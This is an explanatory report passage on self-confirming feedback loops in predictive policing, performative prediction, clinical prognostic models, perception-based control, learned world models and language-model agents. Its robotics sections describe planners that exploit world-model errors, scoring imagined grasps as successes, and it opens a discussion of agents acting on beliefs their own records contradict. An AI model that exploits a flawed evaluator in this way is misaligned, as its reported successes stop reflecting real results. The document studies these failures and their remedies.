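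In this model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, the officer goes to the district matching a ball drawn at random, which then goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. The officer finds crime at its true rate in both districts, which is a generous assumption about the police.

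Suppose the two crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first find is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next find is in A with probability 2/3. After two finds, the three possible outcomes (both in A, both in B, or one in each) each have probability 1/3. After any number of finds, every possible mix is equally likely. A's share of the patrols eventually settles at a random value anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 20% chance that one of these identical districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

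The share has no tendency to return to one half, because a district with 70% of the balls gets 70% of the visits, which produce 70% of the finds. The new records therefore seem to confirm the old ones. Starting with a longer record makes the outcome less random but preserves any imbalance in that record. In Ensign and colleagues' data, the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal, an urn that started with those numbers would settle at about 62% for the first area, give or take 3 points.

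The result is more extreme when the rates differ. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the patrols approaches 100%. When patrols are split evenly, B accounts for 52.4% of the crimes found, so it gets more visits, which increase its share of the crimes found further.

This limit can take a very long time to reach. Whenever A's records grow by 1%, B's grow by about 1.1%, so the ratio between them changes very slowly. For B's share to rise from 50% to 90%, A's records would have to multiply by about 3.5 billion. No police force will record that many crimes, so in practice the starting record and early luck would matter more than the difference in crime rates. If B's rate were double A's, a ninefold increase in A's records would be enough.

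A learner trapped by a decoy stops trying the better option, but the urn can go wrong even while the officer still visits both districts, because it counts crimes found instead of crimes found per visit.

### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues correct this by keeping each record of a crime an officer discovers with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. Suppose 900 of 1,000 visits go to A and 100 to B, and both have a crime rate of 10%. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves about 9 from each, which is the correct ratio, but discards about 82 of the 100 records. Giving each record a weight that falls as patrols increase, a standard method in survey statistics, would achieve the same balance without discarding any.

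Residents' calls also weaken the loop, because people can report crimes where no officer is present. The table shows the higher-crime district's eventual share of patrols. The last column gives the solutions to Ensign and colleagues' equation when discovered and reported crimes count equally in the record. The Oakland rates are estimates of daily drug use incidents.

| Crime rates | Correct share | Discovered crimes only | Half the weight on reports |
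|---|---|---|---|
| 11% and 10% of visits | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's two busiest areas, 3.69 and 2.82 a day | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's busiest area and a random one, 3.69 and 2.36 a day | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

In these examples, reports remove most of the error but, as Ensign and colleagues stress, not all of it. The calculation assumes that residents everywhere report the same fraction of crimes, which is doubtful. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) ran a simulation modelled on victim survey data from Bogotá, Colombia. When reporting rates differed between districts, the predicted hotspots moved from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting to districts where victims reported more. Like the thermostat's 3-degree error, this kind of error need not grow, but it doesn't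 show up in the police's own records.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

The best-known study of this problem, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), compares police records of drug arrests in Oakland with a separate estimate of drug use. It combines a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

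Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading seller of such software. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, in that each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place. They ran it for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it would have marked for extra patrols. The patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

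So far, this shows an algorithm reproducing a skewed record without feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in a targeted square by 20%, and fed those crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares then widened over the year. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use actual predictions made for a police force.

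Critics also questioned whether drug crimes happen where drug users live. In its defence of the study, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because extra crimes found in targeted places would distort even a representative record. This is right, but the result then depends entirely on whether patrols actually add crimes to the record.

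### What patrols do to real records

PredPol's defenders argue that drug arrests are the wrong test. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, note that most such systems use crimes reported by the public, such as burglary and car theft. They analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random.

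The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests and recorded crime in the target areas both roughly doubled with the algorithm's maps, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. Because the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, it could not detect a skew that both kinds of map shared. The trial therefore gives some evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than existing practice, but little evidence about feedback. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the original 2015 study of the trial, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

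In *Algorithmic Policing*, the economist Ranae Jabri (2023) measured part of the loop in a large American jurisdiction where PredPol marked squares of 500 by 500 feet for patrols. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the forecasts, which changed the squares that officers saw. PredPol's software kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones that they never saw on a map.

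Serious property and violent crime fell by about 30% in the patrolled squares, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%. Calls about gunshots rose by slightly more than 0.5 per 1,000 squares per shift. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the evidence was weaker.

These results have opposite effects on the loop. If patrols deter burglaries, the square's record improves, its forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere. This negative feedback makes a successful forecast look like a false alarm. Patrols also increased calls about gunshots, which were among the inputs to the forecasts and so would raise the square's forecast. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecasts use, and is most concerned about minor offences that officers have discretion to record. The study did not follow the changed records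 through later forecasts, so it measured only one step of the loop.

### When retraining makes a prediction come true

Deterrence is already an example of a decision that changes an outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average prediction error on the data it brings about:

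PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Deploying a model θ produces data with distribution D(θ). The model is performatively stable if no other model would fit that data better, so retraining on it returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ), which measures each model's expected loss on the data that model would itself produce.

A version of the coin-flipping example shows how these differ. A lender has two equal-sized groups of borrowers. Its model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe group. The lender charges more interest when the predicted default rate is higher, and higher interest causes more defaults, so the true default rates are 0.7 + 0.25θ and 0.3 − 0.25θ. The lender trains its first model on data from a time when everyone paid the same interest rate, and retrains it after each round of loans.

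| Model | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.0% | 75.0% | 0.190 |
| Second | 75.0% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Third | 76.3% | 76.6% | 0.179 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90.0% | 80.0% | 0.170 |

This is the recursion for errors from the start of the report, with a carry-over factor of 0.25. Each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining gap, so the predictions soon become accurate. The lender would see no fault in the stable model because its forecasts are correct. But the lender would be wrong to treat 76.7% as a fact about the borrowers, since only 70% would have defaulted at the ordinary rate.

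The optimal model, which has the lowest average error, exaggerates the difference between the groups. This pushes the risky group's default rate up to 80% and the safe group's down to 20%. More extreme outcomes are easier to predict, so the average error is lower than the stable model's, even though the forecasts are no longer accurate for either group. The model is optimal only for prediction, and the risky borrowers would be better off with any other model in the table.

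Retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how sharply the loss curves and β how quickly its slope can change. Even then, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data it gives rise to. For example, suppose the model's parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is ½θ² − θz, and the data z average 0.75θ. The best fit to the current data is then 0.75 times the current θ, so retraining moves θ towards zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

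Many lenders and hospitals act on a cut-off, such as refusing everyone above a certain risk. A tiny change in the model can move people across the cut-off and abruptly change the data. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), there may be no stable model in such cases. The paper describes a recent result by Farina and Perdomo that avoids this problem by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds. This random choice is approximately stable on average. The method makes stability easier to reach, but it doesn't make a stable result better for the people affected.

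### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

In medicine, a decision based on a prediction can shorten patients' lives without making the prediction look worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital starts using a model to reserve it for patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them, even though these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

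The table uses invented numbers for this example, with 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours and raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: survivors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: survivors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
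| Total deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5. The new policy causes 20 more deaths but raises the AUC, because it moves the two groups' outcomes further apart.

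A useful model, by contrast, can score worse once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. If doctors use the model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, they prevent 20 heart attacks, and the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the harmful radiotherapy model.

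Calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, reveals a change. The radiotherapy model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either it changed no treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes. Good calibration in both periods is therefore a sign that the model was useless for deciding on treatment.

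The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which here would remove the warning. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the prediction would be correct, making the model performatively stable. The new records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from them that the treatment works. Changed outcomes and selective observation would then reinforce each other, and all three conditions for a self-confirming loop would hold.

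*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, their survival may fall further. Later improvements could make ECMO worthwhile for these patients, but the hospital's data would not show the benefit.

Both medical examples are hypothetical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations without patient data, in which harmful models appeared with ordinary treatment effects and sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Their theorems assume two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. They also describe a real practice that could lead to this problem, in which doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating small-cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms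 those patients depends on how well they would have responded to treatment, which the scores don't measure.

### How little anyone has measured

The most direct test would be a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors get access to the model, then compare outcomes for the patients of doctors with and without it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, found only a handful of such trials. Many studies compare outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model, so they can't easily separate the model's effect from other changes over the same period.

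Cut-offs offer an easier test. People just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike but receive different decisions, so a jump in outcomes there shows the decision's effect. Jabri used this method as a second check and again found that patrols reduced serious crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that the method measures the effect only for people at the cut-off. It would not help in the radiotherapy example, where every patient is far from the cut-off.

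Theory and simulation have advanced much faster than measurement. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites only three papers for empirical examples, the latest from 2025. In policing, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated about a year of patrols in Baltimore and found that the patrols became less evenly spread. But it treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes committed, and it leaves out deterrence, the effect for which Jabri found the clearest evidence. The Markup says independent studies are lacking because the companies have not released their raw data.

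Researchers may be able to get some of the missing data elsewhere. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (2025) used phone data to measure how much time officers spend in different neighbourhoods. Officers spent more time in areas with larger Black or Hispanic populations, and differences in violent crime and social conditions explained only part of the gap. The study measures patrols independently of crime records, although it isn't about an algorithm. A police force would need figures like these to work out how much crime its officers find per visit.

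## How do errors grow when a controller relies on a learned perception or world model?

A car that steers by camera changes its own next picture many times a second, whereas a police forecast takes weeks or months to change the records it will later learn from. If the car's neural network misjudges its place in the lane, the car moves, and the camera takes the next picture from a slightly different place. Networks tend to be least accurate where training examples are scarce, and many of the examples come from competent drivers, who rarely stray far from the middle of the lane. A small error can therefore move the car to a place where the network makes a larger one.

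Learned world models, which predict the results of actions, have a related weakness. A planner that picks the action with the best predicted result may pick one that looks good only because the prediction is wrong.

### From a small error to an unfamiliar view

An invented example shows how the growth works. A network estimates how far a car is from the centre of its lane. It is accurate near the centre but underestimates larger offsets, so a true offset of x metres reads as x·(1 − x/2), and anything beyond 2 metres reads as zero. At each step the controller removes half of the offset it sees, while a crosswind pushes the car sideways by d metres:

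x(t+1) = x(t) − ½·x(t)·(1 − x(t)/2) + d

| Step | True offset, d = 0.2 | True offset, d = 0.3 | Estimated offset, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 0.09 |

The car settles about half a metre from the centre in the weaker wind but never settles in the stronger one. The threshold between the two is a push of 0.25 metres. The earlier recursion for errors treated the carry-over factor as constant, but here it rises from 0.5 at the centre of the lane to 1 at an offset of 1 metre. Beyond that point, any further deviation grows.

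For the first ten steps the stronger wind seems harmless, because the offset grows more slowly with each step. After that, the true offset grows faster while the estimated offset shrinks. At step 20 the network estimates that the car is 9 centimetres from the centre, when the car is actually almost 2 metres away.

The faulty region can be much smaller than this. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) studies controllers that treat a learned position estimate as exact. In one example, the estimate is correct within a certain range except at a single point. At that point and everywhere outside the range, it is zero.

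Suppose the range extends 10 units either side of the target, the bad point is at 9, and an uncorrected deviation grows by 20% per step. When a command takes the system to 9, the controller's reading is zero, so it makes no correction. The next position is 10.8, which is outside the range and also reads as zero. After ten steps the deviation is about 56, and the system still appears to be exactly on target.

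One bad point would barely change an error averaged over thousands of images. Dean and Recht therefore argue that a guarantee of stability needs a limit on the worst error anywhere in the range. They prove such a limit for a simple estimator that averages the known positions of similar training images. Their limit on the controller's performance loss shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), where T is the number of training samples and p is the number of position coordinates the estimator must estimate. Halving this second limit takes 32 times as much data for one coordinate, 128 times for three and 1,024 times for six.

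The guarantee also requires that the training data cover a wider region than the system will use, that a second sensor supply the positions during training, and that each position produce a unique image. A long corridor with identical doors would violate the last condition. Dean and Recht found the method workable in simplified simulations of a drone and a car, but the amount of data it needs may explain why nobody offers such guarantees for a camera in ordinary traffic.

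### Searching for failures of the whole loop

Testing a network on its own doesn't show which of its errors matter. Misjudging its position by half a metre puts a drone in far more danger beside a wall than in an empty hall, where the risk is small. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for the errors that lead to an accident.

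Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a small Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple controller used those estimates to steer it back towards the line. They generated an image for each of about a million combinations of position and heading and recorded how the controller would steer in each. They then calculated which starting points would eventually take the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline and off the runway.

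Some starting points were unsafe even with perfect perception. Using the network made many more unsafe, mostly near the left and right edges of the runway. Its errors were unusually large when the aircraft was close to an edge and facing away from the centre, because only a small part of the runway was then in the camera's view. The map of large errors closely resembled the map of unsafe starting points.

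This is the same mechanism as in the lane example, now in a real network, although limited training data may not be the whole explanation. If most of the runway is out of view, the picture contains less information about the aircraft's position. More training pictures of the same kind can't fully make up for that, but a second camera might.

The search is much more thorough than trying random routes, but it could still miss a fault as narrow as the one in Dean and Recht's example, because its grid points are 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it.

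### Misses that last too long

Another approach is to describe the errors statistically and ask how many the controller can tolerate. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models two kinds of error in self-driving cars: measurement noise, and misdetections, in which the software loses an object for a while. In the model, misdetections begin and end at random, at fixed average rates. The paper derives a condition under which the average squared error of the whole system stays bounded.

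Their condition becomes simple when there is only one error to control. Suppose the error shrinks at a rate of 1 per second while the software sees the car ahead and grows at a rate of 0.5 per second while it doesn't. If the software loses the car at a rate of m per second and finds it again at a rate of r per second, the condition is

m < 2·(r − 1)

| Average length of a miss | Average time between misses must exceed |
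|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.8 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.9 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| 1 second or more | No interval is long enough |

In the last row, the squared error grows as e^t during a miss, while the chance that the miss is still going on falls as e^(−rt). If r is 1 or less, a few very long misses dominate the average, however rarely they occur. For a system like this, a detector that misses often but recovers quickly can be safer than one that rarely misses but stays wrong when it does, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

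However, the analysis leaves out the feedback in the lane example. The rates of losing and finding an object are constant, so in the model a car that has drifted into an odd position is no more likely to miss something than one in the middle of its lane. The noise also averages to zero, which excludes a steady offset like the thermostat's. These simplifications make the mathematics possible, but they probably also make the result too optimistic for a network that does worse in unfamiliar places.

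### A stopped car that stays stopped

In these examples the estimate of the car's surroundings is wrong, but a car trained to imitate human or expert driving can also get stuck because of a correct reading of its own speed.

Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then sets off, while the car records ten frames a second. The driver keeps the car still in 299 of the 300 stationary frames. A network that learns the rule "if the speed is zero, stay stopped" is therefore right on 99.7% of these frames without using the colour of the light. Learning to recognise a green light would raise its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, and more recordings of the same kind would not change these proportions.

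On the road, the rule fails badly. After stopping at a light, the car reads a speed of zero, stays where it is and reads zero again. The speedometer is right every time, but the network draws the wrong inference from it. Staying still keeps producing the reading that makes the network stay still, which satisfies the third condition for a self-confirming loop. The case fits the second condition less well, because a pure imitator doesn't check its results.

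In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert in a driving simulator. The cars sometimes stopped and failed to start again, which they called the inertia problem. As a remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This encouraged it to pick up visual cues that explain why a car is moving or standing still, and to rely less on the speedometer.

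If the network sees several recent frames, it can work out the speed by comparing them, so removing the speedometer isn't enough. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) addresses the more general problem of networks learning to repeat the expert's previous action. It proposes training the network to discard information about that action except where it helps to predict the next one.

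### Why a planner finds the errors in its world model

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines a world model as a system that predicts how the relevant parts of the world will change when a robot acts. Some robots use one to compare possible actions before they move, and others train in one because trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks things. According to the survey, a learned simulator may be good enough to rank finished control programs but still be unsafe to optimise a program against.

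The reason is partly statistical. Suppose a planner compares equally good plans, and the world model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction. On average, that prediction is too high by 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The model is unbiased for any plan chosen in advance, but picking the highest prediction introduces a bias that grows as the planner searches more plans.

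Real plans differ in quality, so part of the predicted advantage of the plan that scores highest is usually genuine. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, half of a plan's predicted advantage over the average is real. But errors are rarely the same size everywhere. Suppose 900 plans stay in familiar situations, where errors are about 0.1, and 100 lead to unfamiliar ones, where errors are about 1. If all 1,000 plans are equally good, the plan with the highest predicted value will almost certainly be one of the 100 that lead to unfamiliar situations.

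In adaptive control, disappointing results eliminated overoptimistic models, but a robot that trains entirely inside a world model gets no such correction. The model both predicts what an action will do and generates the images the software uses to judge success, so an optimistic error can persist and the robot learns to exploit it. All three conditions for a self-confirming loop hold until someone runs the robot in the real environment.

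### Grasps that succeed only in the prediction

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner through a fixed world model to make a simulated robot arm pick up a cube and put it somewhere else. In some failures, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search couldn't have fixed this, because the model already predicted excellent results for these plans.

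A planner can also fail when it predicts outcomes correctly but scores them badly. Many planners score a predicted outcome by its distance from the goal in the model's internal coordinates. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't make this distance meaningful, because stretching the coordinates leaves every prediction equally accurate and can reverse which of two goals looks closer. In one of their tests, an agent had to reach a point in another room through a doorway. With one world model and goals 100 steps away, a standard planner succeeded 13% of the time using internal distance and 73% of the time using a learned estimate of the steps remaining.

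In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) improve a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The network practises inside a world model that generates video of what each movement would do, and a classifier decides from the generated frames whether the task has succeeded. In one example, the video shows a successful grasp, but the robot misses when it carries out the same movements.

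Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why such errors build up. The world model generates each stretch of video from frames it has already generated, so early mistakes carry forward. And as the robot improves, its behaviour moves away from that in the world model's training data. Their training curves show that, as a result, the success rate inside the world model could keep rising while the rate in the test environment lagged behind.

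### When planning does worse than acting at random

An agent can do worse with a bad enough world model than with none. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a toy software project. An agent had 12 steps to ship features, fix bugs or tidy up the code. Shipping added technical debt, and debt created bugs. The final score was the number of features shipped minus the number of bugs and half the debt.

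| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Looking three steps ahead with exact code | 7.5 |
| Following a simple fixed rule | 5.0 |
| At random | 3.8 |
| Looking two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

The language model had a written description of the rules but got about 60% of single-step test predictions wrong. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that its predictions steered the planner away from productive actions.

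The score of zero may be partly due to formatting, because the software treated an action as having no effect whenever it could not read the language model's reply. The experiment did not record how much this lowered the score. The planner also looked two steps ahead instead of three, because each prediction was slow. The experiment used a small model running on a laptop and a single toy world, so the result is weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026. It does show that a planner can do worse than chance when it relies on poor predictions.

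In a second comparison, which avoids the formatting problem, Schwoebel and colleagues trained several conventional models on 10,000 recorded steps and planned with each. Planning scored −2.6 with a small neural network that got 70% of familiar test cases exactly right, and 5.6 with another kind of model that got 75% right. The small difference in accuracy hardly explains the gap in scores. The location of the errors matters because a planner may rarely encounter some of them and may choose actions that lead directly to others.

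### Retraining on the planner's own failures

The most direct remedy is to run the planner in the real environment, record what happens and retrain the world model on the recordings. The planner then helps find the model's mistakes. Sommer and Schilling tried this with two world models on the cube task. Doing nothing succeeds 56% of the time on this task because the cube often starts close enough to its goal, and their stricter score accounts for this.

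| World model | Success before | Success after | Stricter score before | Stricter score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

The large gain in the second row took two rounds of retraining. It doesn't directly measure how well retraining cures imaginary grasps, because Sommer and Schilling saw those in LeWM, where there was less room for improvement. They report that these grasps became much rarer, but they can't yet say when such exploitation will return. A retrained planner searches again and may find a different mistake to exploit.

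More data of any kind might have helped, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failures themselves mattered. Jiang and colleagues tested this on two sets of simulated tasks. The robot succeeded 50.0% of the time on these tasks before it practised in the world model.

| Recordings used to train the world model | Some practice starts near the critical moment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original robot program | Yes | 75.8% |
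| 2,500 from the original program | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original and 1,000 from the improved program | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 from the original and 1,000 from the improved program | Yes | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 recordings of the old behaviour added 1.7 points, which may be little more than noise, while 1,000 from the improved program added 6.7 points. This is good evidence that the source of the data matters more than the amount, at least once the world model has learned the old behaviour well.

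Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found something similar with a single world model trained on 200 simulated tasks. On ten new tasks, a planner using the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining the model on 50 recordings of each new task lowered the score to 0.228 when the recordings showed random movements and raised it to 0.362 when they showed experts.

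They also collected recordings by reversing the planner's usual aim, so that it chose and carried out the actions whose predicted results seemed least reliable. This raised the score to 0.325 without an expert. Like dither, the method gives up some performance now for better predictions later. Each score comes from only three attempts at each task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors are mainly a problem of data coverage. In their clearest example, the model was given a maze it had never seen. It put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of another maze from its training data. The toy software project is a partial counterexample. The language model there had been told the rules, and it was about as unreliable with ordinary numbers as with numbers ten or a hundred times larger. It isn't clear that more coverage would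 have helped, but running the rules as code removed the errors completely. That is possible only when someone can write the rules down, and nobody can write down all the rules for how a towel or a wet road behaves.

### Hallucination scores and short rollouts

Retraining requires new recordings, so researchers have also tried to limit the damage from a world model they already have. One way is to estimate how trustworthy each prediction is. Hansen and Wang use three warning signs that need no extra training:

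- The model turns its prediction into a picture and reads the picture back, and the two versions differ.
- The prediction keeps changing during the last steps of the calculation that produces it.
- Repeating the prediction with different random starting noise gives different results.

On about 9,000 test sequences, the correlation between each warning sign and the actual error had a magnitude of about 0.80. Those sequences were ordinary recordings, but a planner selects unusual plans. If it selects plans with high predicted rewards and low warning signs, it may choose ones whose errors the signs miss. The third sign also does not detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as predicting that a cube sticks to the gripper.

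Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, build such a score into training. They generate short pieces of video for movements that a robot has already made, compare them with what the camera really recorded, and train a second network to predict the mismatch as a score H between 0 and 1. During practice in the world model, the robot's reward R becomes

(1 − α·H)·R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.3, a success that the network rates as completely unreliable still earns 70% of its reward. With α at 1 it earns nothing. The weaker penalty worked best on two sets of tasks and the stronger one on a third, where errors built up more, so there is no safe default.

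Average success in simulation rose from 48.7% to 63.7%. A version of WoVR reached 60.9%, but Chen and colleagues left out its retraining step to keep the comparison even, so the result doesn't show that scoring beats retraining. On a physical robot, success rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Shorter rollouts are a simpler way to limit errors. If each predicted step has a 5% chance of going wrong, a 20-step prediction is entirely correct 36% of the time, and a 5-step prediction 77% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some of the practice from real frames recorded just before the point where the robot usually fails. In their comparison, this added 2.8 points.

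The method can't correct errors in the first few steps, and grasping often goes wrong in an instant. It also requires someone to know where the critical moment is. Jiang and colleagues set one for each task based on where the original program tended to fail, but an improved program may fail at a different point.

Scores and short rollouts reduce how much the robot learns from bad predictions, but they do not correct the predictions. Of the three remedies, only retraining on new recordings can expose an error that the world model makes confidently and consistently, because the recordings provide evidence the model did not generate. Scores and short rollouts are still useful between rounds of retraining, which take time on a real robot.

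### What simulated benchmarks leave untested

Most of these results come from simulators. Even the "real" failures in Sommer and Schilling's experiment were simulated. The simulator is still a fair test of whether a planner exploits its world model, because it is independent of the model's predictions. But a simulator can be reset after every failure, and its software can check exactly whether the cube reached its goal. On a physical robot, a person or another network has to judge success, and either can be wrong.

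Hansen and Wang note that their tasks leave out sensor noise and situations where the robot sees only part of what matters. The taxiing network was trained on images from the same flight simulator used to test it, so the search couldn't reveal how it would cope with a dirty lens or faded runway markings. Yan and colleagues cite an argument that realistic images may not be essential for safety tests if the simulated errors have the right statistics. This is plausible, but the statistics would have to include how long errors last and how they depend on what the vehicle has just done.

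The best physical evidence is from Jiang and colleagues, who tested two robot arms with 90 attempts on each before training and 90 after. Success rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise arm, a change too large to put down to luck, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a cheaper arm with noisier control. All the tasks took place on a table, and they expect errors to build up more in longer tasks and on robots that move around.

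Retraining on failures is also only practical when the failures do little harm. A robot can learn from a recording of itself dropping a banana, but a car can't leave the road to collect training data. Its developers have to rely on simulation, test tracks and the near misses that other drivers happen to record.

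## Why do language-model agents act on false beliefs that their own records contradict?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web or changing a database, and reads the results before choosing the next one. Its record of the task is a text containing the user's request, the agent's own messages and actions, and the replies from the software it uses. A robot that practises inside a world model may never encounter evidence against a false prediction. A language-model agent often has such evidence in its record but may still carry on as before.

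*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief state" for an agent's working picture of its environment. "Belief" here means only that picture, which has the same role as the estimate in a control system. In the paper's equations, each new observation depends on both the environment and the current belief, and then updates the belief. An early error can therefore affect what the agent notices later.

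### When a model's own guess counts as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains one way a language-model agent can come to act on a false belief that its own records contradict. In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but never told where the prize was, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

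Suppose the model now chooses a box by imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it is equally likely to open either box. But in the recordings, the opened box always contained the prize. The model therefore predicts with certainty that whichever box it opens will contain the prize, when the true chance is one half.

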